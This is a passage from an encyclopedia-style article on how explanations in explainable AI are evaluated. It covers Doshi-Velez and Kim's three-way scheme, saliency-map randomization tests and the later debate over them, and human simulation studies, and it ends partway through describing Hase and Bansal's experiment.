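# Application-grounded, human-grounded and functionally grounded evaluation in explainable AI

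## The three kinds of evaluation and the problem they were meant to solve

Explainable AI is the part of machine-learning research that tries to make models understandable to people. It produces explanations, which are texts, pictures, lists or simplified models that show how a model works in general or why it gave a particular output. Researchers have invented many ways of producing explanations but have had more trouble establishing whether a given explanation is good. Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) introduced a widely used scheme that sorts tests of explanations into three kinds. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real task using the explanation. In human-grounded evaluation, people, often laypeople, do a simplified task. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the explanation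 by a formal measure.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that trained several models on past pneumonia patients. The models estimated a patient's risk of death to help doctors decide whether to admit the patient or treat them at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The project still rejected them because a less accurate system that learned readable rules had produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care and the treatment worked, but it was dangerous to use the rule to decide whom to send home.

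The team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and knew several ways to correct it. But they could not interpret the networks to find out what else needed correcting.

### Simple models and after-the-fact explanations

The project went ahead with models that people could read. Its logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but people could see the weight responsible and change it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a strict form of readability called simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Later experimenters mostly use the word more loosely, for how well a person can predict the model's output on new inputs. Lipton points out that simple types of model are not always simulatable, since a linear model with a huge number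 of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Readable models need not be much less accurate, either. Caruana and colleagues fitted a model to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, adding up separate curves for single features and a few pairs of features. It scored 0.857, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.846. The asthma pattern appeared as one of 56 graphs, and an expert could delete or redraw that graph.

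The alternative is to keep the complicated model and explain it afterwards, or "post hoc". A common form is feature attribution, which assigns each part of the input a number for how much it matters to the output. For an image such as a chest X-ray, the parts are pixels, and researchers draw the numbers as a heat map called a saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed saliency maps from the gradient, which measures how fast the model's score for a class would change with a tiny change in each pixel. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. The map describes the model's behaviour only for images very close to the original, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

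*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that needs no access to the model's internals. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by switching features off at random, records the model's output on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the real model f near the input, π defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity. The weights of g are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model diagnoses flu, and LIME shows the doctor sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

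SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), splits the output into a sum:

output = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

where φ₀ is the model's average prediction and every other φ is one feature's share. The shares are Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Some invented figures show how it works. The average predicted risk is 11%, and the model gives an 80-year-old with asthma 15%. Reveal the age first and the expected prediction rises to 21%; reveal the asthma next and it falls to 15%. In the other order, asthma takes it from 11% to 9% and age from 9% to 15%. SHAP averages over the orders, so age gets +8 points and asthma −4.

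Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division satisfies three conditions: the shares add up to the output, an absent feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to make that feature contribute more. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so exact computation soon becomes impractical, and most uses of SHAP rely on approximations.

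### Why an explanation is hard to grade

The explanation "asthma −4" is a claim about the model, and it may be wrong. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an after-the-fact explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation can also match a model's outputs without being faithful. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the available data, so a second model built on race could mimic the first quite well while giving a false account of how it works.

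There is usually no ground truth for checking an explanation. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) compares the situation to judging how well an algorithm has grouped unlabelled data, where researchers have to rely on internal criteria. People cannot supply the ground truth either. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether its explanations were correct would not need them. People can instead judge plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is. A doctor would find "asthma raises the risk" entirely plausible, but it would probably have been false as an account of the pneumonia networks.

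### Incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that evaluation of interpretability rested on "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then competed to optimise within it. Neither approach helps anyone choose between a model that uses few features and one that compares each case with a few typical cases.

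Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore began by asking why people want explanations. They list ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that don't need them, because either errors have minor consequences or long study and use have earned the system trust. They argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. Lipton had made a similar argument a year earlier, tracing the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what a model optimises and the consequences of using it in the real world.

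Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in a missile's estimated position and reason with it. An incomplete problem contains an error that nobody has quantified, because something important is missing from the formulation. The pneumonia models are a good example. More patients from the same hospitals would have reduced the models' uncertainty but not removed the asthma rule, since the records did not separate the danger of the disease from the effect of intensive care.

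The paper gives five situations of this kind. A scientist wants knowledge but cannot specify its form in advance. An engineer cannot list every way in which a complex system might fail. A lender wants a fair model, but fairness is too abstract to encode fully, or the model has a bias nobody thought of. A clinical system optimises cholesterol control but does not account for whether patients will keep taking the drugs. Finally, two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, compete, and people have to settle the trade-off case by case. In each situation, an explanation is one way to make the gap visible.

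This is a persuasive account of why people want to see inside a model, but a weaker argument for after-the-fact explanation. A second, readable model trained on the same patients exposed the asthma problem, and no one in the 1990s tested whether a list of attributions from the neural network would have exposed it too.

### Who does what in each kind of test

In an application-grounded evaluation of the pneumonia model, physicians make admission decisions. Some see only the risk estimate and others also see SHAP values, and the experimenters count how many patients at real risk each group would send home. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept a shortened or partial version of the task, which makes it easier to recruit experts. They set a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by people help other people do the same task. The experimenters would then compare physicians who have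 the SHAP values with physicians who have a colleague's written reasons. Such studies take a lot of experts' time and need careful design, but they directly test how well the system does its intended job.

Human-grounded evaluation keeps the essence of the task and drops the experts. It is cheaper, the pool of participants is larger, and it suits general questions, such as which explanations people grasp under severe time pressure. Ideally the result depends only on the explanation and not on whether the model's prediction was correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three tasks:

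- Binary forced choice: people see two explanations and pick the better one.
- Forward simulation: people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, right or wrong.
- Counterfactual simulation: people see an input, an explanation and an output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. (In later experiments the name often means predicting the output for an altered input.)

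Suppose lay volunteers study a model's attributions for a few dozen pneumonia patients and then see a new case, an 80-year-old with asthma. In forward simulation, the correct answer is that the model will rate this patient's risk lower than it would without the asthma, even though this is medically wrong. Volunteers who answer correctly have learned something true about the model. In a forced choice between explanations, they could easily prefer a list that omits asthma or counts it as a danger, because it looks more sensible.

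Functionally grounded evaluation uses a computed measure instead of volunteers. An evaluator could count the features in the explanation, on the theory that short lists are easier to understand, or change the asthma entry in the patient's record and check whether the model's estimate moves in the direction the attribution implies. These tests cost little and need no ethics approval.

The three kinds of evaluation can give different results for the same method. SHAP values might pass the record-changing check and make volunteers good at forward simulation, yet physicians might still ignore them on a busy shift. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite case, a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's output. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the punctuation unconvincing,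 distrust those outputs, and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. The system would do well on an application-grounded test and fail any decent test of faithfulness, and both results would be correct. It would be useful to a hospital that only wants better admissions decisions, but not to one looking for hidden rules like the asthma one.

### Two conditions on the scheme

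One of the conditions Doshi-Velez and Kim attached to their scheme, and that later work often neglected, is that the evaluation must match the claim. Researchers who claim that an explanation helps doctors need to test it with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task, but formal scores can be enough to support a claim about a better algorithm for fitting sparse models.

A formal score is a proxy for explanation quality, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once human experiments have validated it. Both of their examples state this assumption in brackets. In one, a researcher may report that a new method gives sparser models if human experiments have already shown that sparsity helps. They also allow formal scores when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

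According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most evaluations of feature attribution are still functionally grounded, and application-grounded ones remain rare. *Position* (2026), which calls for explainability research to put foundations before ad hoc methods, still asks whether papers make falsifiable claims and test their methods with people in the intended setting.

The terms have also changed meaning, which makes the second condition harder to apply. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, equate functionally grounded evaluation with faithfulness and human-grounded evaluation with simulatability. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of a formal score was sparsity, which is a proxy for human understanding, so tests on people can check it. A faithfulness score is a proxy for something people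 cannot observe, and if Jacovi and Goldberg are right, no user study can validate it.

Without some other check, an attribution method's good score may reflect little more than the choice of measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that whether an explanation counts as faithful can depend on how researchers test for faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a check in which researchers plant a known shortcut in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and see whether the attribution method ranks it near the top.

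### The matrix of tasks and methods

If each kind of test measures something different, it would be useful to know when the results of a cheap test predict those of an expensive one. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table for this, with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and cells recording how well people did the task with that method. One sample cell would record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helps doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States.

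If enough cells were filled, researchers could apply the mathematics of recommender systems, which predict a viewer's rating of a film from other people's ratings of other films. Factorising the table would place each task and each method along a few hidden dimensions, and researchers could use those positions to choose a method to try on a new task. Doshi-Velez and Kim guessed that the dimensions for tasks might include how long the user has, how expert the user is, what part of the problem is incomplete, and whether the user needs the reasons for one decision or the general pattern. The dimensions for methods might include what the units of explanation are, how many there are and how they combine.

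The table is hard to fill because every cell requires an application-grounded study. Ten tasks and ten methods would require a hundred studies, each with its own experts and measure of success. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped for shared repositories of problems, linked to specialists who had agreed to take part. They also suggested testing their guesses about the dimensions in cheaper human-grounded experiments, but this works only if the simplified tasks preserve whatever makes the real ones hard, which is one of the things the table was meant to establish.

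### Later proposals to redraw the categories

The 2017 scheme remains the usual starting point, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still finds its influence in current taxonomies. Some reviews, such as *Unifying VXAI* (2025), reduce it to two categories, evaluation with people and evaluation without them. This is simpler, but it groups studies of experts doing real tasks with studies of laypeople doing simplified ones.

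Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, prefer to sort tests by what they examine: the information in the explanation, the understanding it produces, or the final goal, such as warranted trust or better decisions. They do this to help identify why an explanation fails. If physicians do no better with SHAP values, the result alone does not show whether the values were wrong, the physicians misread them, or the physicians understood them but had no use for the information. A positive result can also mislead, since an explanation may raise trust merely by making an output look justified.

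In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024), Sokol and Vogt borrow from software engineering, where programmers test each component alone, then in combination, then as a complete product with users. They would separately test the algorithm that extracts the information, the display that presents it, and the exchange through which the user receives it. An explanation can then be judged correct but ineffective, which wastes effort, or effective but incorrect, which is more dangerous. They expect this approach to save work because a new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation would need only algorithmic checks, since people have already tested the type. But this depends on human results carrying over to new settings, and Sokol and Vogt themselves report that such results often do not generalise and that realistic studies with experts can produce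 very different results from simplified ones.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) tie an explanation's value to one specified decision. They separate three quantities: the best performance any decision-maker could reach with the explanation, the part of that value that people's unaided decisions do not already capture, and the improvement real people show when given the explanation. If the first quantity were large and the second small for the pneumonia doctor, the SHAP values would mostly repeat what the doctor already takes into account.

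## Randomization tests: do saliency maps depend on the model?

Researchers have no correct saliency map to check against, but they can sometimes show that a map cannot be faithful. If a map stays the same after they destroy everything the model learned, it does not reflect what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two functionally grounded tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second model on the same images with shuffled labels and compares the two models' maps.

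One of their examples is a network that estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray. They applied guided backpropagation, a method known for crisp, attractive maps, to the trained network and to the same network with completely random weights. The two maps were almost indistinguishable, so a radiologist could not have used them to tell the working model from the useless one.

### The methods

Let S(x) be the model's score for one class, given an image x, and let ⊙ mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. The main methods in the study were:

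- **Gradient:** ∂S/∂x, the plain saliency map that Simonyan and colleagues used.
- **Input times gradient:** x ⊙ ∂S/∂x.
- **Integrated gradients:** (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα. Here x̄ is a reference input, usually a black image, and the integral averages the gradient along the straight line from x̄ to x.
- **Guided backpropagation:** the gradient with one change to the backward pass. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The ordinary backward pass blocks the signal R at units that were off. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the signal is negative: Rˡ = 1[Rˡ⁺¹ > 0] · 1[fˡ > 0] · Rˡ⁺¹, where f is the unit's activation.
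- **GradCAM:** a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by the average gradient of S with respect to it, adds them up and keeps the positive part. Guided GradCAM multiplies this by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.

The study also covered SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.

### What the experimenters did

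For photographs, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in the ImageNet collection. They randomized it in 17 steps, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down until no trained weights remained. They call this cascading randomization, and they recomputed the maps after each step. In a separate experiment, they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest trained, to find out which layers each method depends on. They repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

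The experimenters compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two were versions of Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by importance and measures how well the rankings agree. One version used signed values and the other used absolute values, so that strong evidence for a class counted the same as strong evidence against it. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of two maps using their averages, variances and covariance. The fourth correlated histograms of gradients (HOGs), which summarise the directions of edges in each map. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps with Gaussian noise, and all four scores were within 0.002 of zero.

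The gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the weights did, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed because their maps showed no change on any network or dataset, however much of the model was randomized. GradCAM's pass is less clear-cut, because its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed high, like those of the two failing methods.

Integrated gradients and input times gradient were harder to judge. In their maps for a photo of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network had become random. Rank correlation with absolute values, SSIM and HOGs all stayed high, but signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, because the maps still highlighted the same pixels but with scrambled signs.

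For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained each network until it got more than 95% of them right. The networks could do this only by memorising the labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. This test answers a possible objection to the weight test, that a network with random weights is too unlike a trained one to be a good test of methods meant for trained networks. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and GradCAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. In integrated gradients and input times gradient maps, the signs changed but the digit remained easy to see, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

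### Why the outline survives

A model with two input pixels and no hidden layers can reproduce the scrambled signs. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the image is x = (3, 0), the trained weights are (2, −1) and the random weights are (−1, 4).

| | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | −3 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (−1, 4) |
| Input times gradient | (6, 0) | (−3, 0) |

The gradient map is the weights, so it changes completely. Input times gradient highlights only the first pixel in both models. If the display takes absolute values and scales the largest to 1, as many displays do, both pictures are (1, 0). The second pixel has the largest weight in the random model, but it is black, so its attribution is zero whatever the weight.

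For a linear model, integrated gradients with a black reference gives the same attribution as input times gradient. The gradient is w at every point on the line from the reference to the image, so its average is w and the attribution is x ⊙ w. The paper mistakenly prints w/2. The attributions should add up to the difference between the scores of the image and the reference, which is 6 here, and the halved version would give 3. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's argument that the image contributes a fixed pattern to the map that randomization cannot remove.

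I would call the numbers in this example faithful, because the first pixel did contribute 6 to one score and −3 to the other. The problem is the display, which drops the sign.

Convolutional networks have another source of outlines, which affects even the plain gradient. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3×3 filter w over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

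∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1 and a is 1 where the unit is on and 0 where it is off. The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which of the nine units around it are on. In a uniform area they are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge the pattern is mixed.

A made-up one-dimensional example shows the effect. The row of pixels is 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 and the filter is (−1, 3, −1). The filter's output is positive everywhere except at the last dark pixel, where it is −1 + 3 − 3 = −1, so that unit is off. The gradient is 1 in the flat areas and 2, −2, 2 across the edge. This filter is untrained, and most filters that mix positive and negative weights can do something similar.

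This led Adebayo and colleagues to compare saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no model or training data, but its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps, particularly those from guided backpropagation. An object's edges often coincide with what a person expects the model to use, so a viewer can easily mistake them for an explanation.

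Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) later explained the behaviour of guided backpropagation in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They prove that in a random network with one large hidden layer, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image. Each hidden unit's weights can be pictured as an arrow in the same space as the image, and the unit is on only if its arrow points to the same side as the image. The ordinary gradient adds up the arrows of these units with positive and negative multipliers, so they mostly cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive multipliers, so the sum points in the direction of the image.

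*When Explanations Lie* (2019) examines a related problem in some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the network's output score backwards and divides it at each layer among the units that contributed. These versions count only positive contributions, so each backward step multiplies by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. The upper layers can then change the strength of the map but not its pattern, even though they decide which class the network picks.

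### Absolute values and shared black pixels

The dispute over measurement started before the main paper came out. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a workshop paper by part of the same team, reported that random and trained networks produce visually and quantitatively similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped invent integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018), objecting to how the workshop paper had measured that method.

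Sundararajan and Taly traced the workshop paper's result to its taking absolute values before computing the rank correlation and its including pixels whose attribution was bound to be zero. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black reference, those pixels have an attribution of exactly zero whatever the network, and rank correlation counts the shared zeros as agreement. They showed that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of the entries in each is set to zero.

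When they left out the black pixels, the correlation fell sharply once the output layer was random, and levelled off at about 0.4. They could explain this remaining correlation, because multiplying the same image by two different sets of random numbers gives results with an average correlation of 0.424 in absolute value. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.0.

This refutes the claim that the numbers from integrated gradients don't depend on the model, at least on MNIST, the only dataset Sundararajan and Taly examined. Partly in response, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports correlations both with and without signs. But people usually look at the picture, and many pictures leave out the sign. Sundararajan and Taly agree that attribution maps need more careful visualisation, and they suggest showing positive and negative attributions on separate channels.

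Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested the role of the image by removing the factor (x − x̄) from integrated gradients. Without it, the maps for Inception looked random from the third randomized layer on, and SSIM was about half what it was with the factor. They also ran the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. There, randomization changed the maps with or without the factor, and the median similarity to the originals was close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers with no visible shape, and the word's attribution is a sum over that list, in which positive and negative terms tend to cancel. A method's failure on images is therefore weak evidence about how it behaves on text.

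### Whether the choice of task decides the result

MNIST has only one thing in each picture. A trained network should attend to the digit, and a random network that responds to whatever is there will also produce a map of the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps in such a case say nothing about the method. In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, since it influences both what the model learns and which images the experimenter tests it on. They propose averaging the difference between the maps over several tasks t:

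Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

In this formula S is the saliency map, Mₜ is the model trained on task t and M′ is the random model.

They then designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to say whether a digit was complete. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. In the third, they paired photos from two groups of ImageNet classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label was always the one from the first group. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. In the espresso example, the random network's map covered both photos, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso.

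These comparisons are example images judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned against. I still find them convincing because the maps differ in which object they highlight, not just in texture. They also fit Zheng and colleagues' theorem. A random network gives back the whole picture, and a trained network can give back less if it has learned to ignore something.

The claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model is therefore too strong. But this doesn't help the radiologist with the bone X-ray, who has an ordinary image and two identical maps. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the careful version of the test may be too weak to distinguish one method from another, not that guided backpropagation is a good method.

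The test's result also depends on the type of network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the weight test to three object detectors and used a checklist of visual features to score how much the maps changed, with higher scores for more change. Guided backpropagation scored 1 on Faster R-CNN, 5 on SSD and 7 on EfficientDet-D0. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so the rule that defines guided backpropagation never applies and the method reduces to the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which kept SSIM high. The scores come from only 15 detections, but the explanation for EfficientDet-D0 follows from the method's definition.

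### Noise, and what top-down randomization leaves intact

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly in tests that randomize the model's weights. But when the team blurred the regions each map marked as most important and measured how far the model's score fell, the same methods clearly beat the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients. Several team members had helped create LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but their main arguments are mathematical and readers can check them.

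One argument concerns noise. For patches A and B from two maps, SSIM contains the product

[(2μₐμᵦ + C₁) / (μₐ² + μᵦ² + C₁)] · [(2σₐᵦ + C₂) / (σₐ² + σᵦ² + C₂)]

where the μ terms are averages, σₐ² and σᵦ² are variances, σₐᵦ is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Two unrelated maps have a covariance of about zero, so the second factor is small. Low similarity counts as success in this test, which means that a method that outputs fresh random noise gets close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are themselves noisy, and this gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

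The other argument is that the network keeps some of what it learned when an experimenter randomizes only the upper layers. The lower layers are unchanged, so if they don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, and a faithful map should leave the patch dark both before and after randomization. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups have the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large, and random weights give that group a positive weighted total. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the other group's total matches or exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

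Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer inside such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. Because the network's output had barely changed, it was correct for the saliency map to stay almost identical.

This is a good reason not to rank methods by how fast their maps change, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has any effect. But the argument about lower layers no longer applies once those layers are random too. Guided backpropagation still failed the test at that point in the 2018 experiments, and the bone X-ray comparison used a completely random network.

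Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One of them, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomization test), averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, and randomizes from the bottom layer up. Gradient-based methods did worse under it, while the scores of guided backpropagation and one version of LRP barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so by this measure noise explains a fairly small part of the original ranking.

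Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It calculates

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

where e is the original map, ê is the map from a fully random network and ξ is the entropy of the map's values, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over their range. A faithful map should become more disordered when the model does. Under this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 result.

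The new ranking should not be treated as the correct one, because no method ranked first across all the networks and datasets, and in some settings a map of pure random numbers ranked above GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP. Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the tests' scores stayed stable under trivial disturbances and responded to serious ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69. In each of the 16 settings, one of the revised versions scored highest, but sometimes by a tiny margin and never above 0.74. Every attribution method's maps changed at least somewhat when the model was randomized, so all the methods pass if any change is enough.

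### Results from 2026

Researchers still routinely run the weight test when they introduce a method or apply one in a new field, but the result can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with a built-in explanation map. After full randomization, the overlap between the top 10% of patches in the old and new maps was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the method had clearly failed the test. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values, even if their peaks are in different places.

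*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a similar disagreement for a new variant of LRP. After the last three layers of a network were randomized, SSIM changed, with values of about 0.45 to 0.56, but the other measures hardly did. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to a weather model, uses Pearson correlation because most of the attributions are almost zero and would inflate rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly found a similar problem with black pixels. *GNN-VIEW* also compares each map with the input, which is sensible for any method that multiplies by the input.

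*FedXCrop* (2026) tested maps for a model that detects crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. The figures are rank correlations with the original map:

| Randomized so far | GradCAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because low-level image structure determines much of its map. Binder and colleagues' argument suggests a more favorable interpretation. Most of the trained network is still in place in the first two rows, so the correlation there might reflect learned features. If image structure alone were responsible, the correlation should have survived full randomization, but most of it disappeared.

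How a model was trained can also affect the result. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that randomization changed the maps from a network pretrained on ImageNet more than those from the same type of network trained from scratch. A method that looks insensitive to randomization on a weakly trained model may be more sensitive on a stronger one.

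### What a pass is worth

A saliency method needs to pass randomization tests if it will be used to debug a model, find out what the model learned from its labels, or look for a hidden rule like the one about asthma. A map that is the same for a trained network and a random one cannot help with any of these tasks. Someone who only wants the outline of the main object in a photo doesn't need a map that depends on the model, and an edge detector might do.

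Even for debugging, a failure counts against a method only if the model's behaviour on that image changed. *Unifying VXAI* describes an opposite test, in which a change in the map counts as a fault. The experimenter shifts all the inputs by a constant and adjusts the first layer's biases to compensate, so the model's internal computations and outputs stay exactly the same.

Passing the test is not enough for any of these uses. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that a method can pass both the weight test and the label test and still be uninformative for later tasks. For example, suppose we reverse the sign of every SHAP value for the 80-year-old pneumonia patient, including the +8 for age and the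 −4 for asthma. The reversed values change just as much as the originals when someone randomizes the model, so they get the same rank correlation and the same test result. But a doctor reading them would conclude that asthma raised this patient's predicted risk, when it lowered it.

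## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a model

In a simulation test, participants see some of a model's behaviour, with or without explanations, and then predict its output on other cases. The reversed SHAP values would fail such a test, because a doctor who relied on them would wrongly predict the model's output for the next asthma patient. These tests are human-grounded evaluations, usually with students or online workers as participants.

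### How a simulation test can go wrong

In forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed it, people see an explanation of the output they have to predict, and many explanations reveal that output. LIME, for example, reports a predicted probability, so a participant can read off the output without learning anything about how the model behaves.

People can also predict a model's outputs well by guessing the true label. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the right answers can predict 90% of its outputs without using the explanations.

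A third problem is the lack of a no-explanation control. Without one, experimenters may credit the explanations with what people learned from the examples. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, measured how much people can learn from examples alone. Their model answered questions about photos. Each of 280 online workers saw one question paired with 100 photos, 50 for training and 50 for testing. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

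When workers were told after each training photo what the model had done, their accuracy rose from 62.66% to 75.75% on the first task and from 21.27% to 51.11% on the second. Workers noticed, for instance, that the model often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photo showed. Adding explanations to this feedback made no significant difference, whether they were bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers, maps of its attention, or GradCAM maps. Without a feedback-only group, a researcher could easily have credited the attention or GradCAM maps with the 30-point gain on the second task.

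The confidence bars contained little information about when the model would fail. A small network given only the top five confidences predicted the model's failures with 61.43% accuracy, compared with 58.29% for always predicting success. A similar network given all 1,000 of the model's output probabilities reached 81%, so the information existed but not in a form that a person could read.

### A test with four phases

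Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed an experiment to avoid all three problems. They used two neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Their forward simulation test had four phases:

1. Students study 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
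2. They predict the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output on the same new inputs again.

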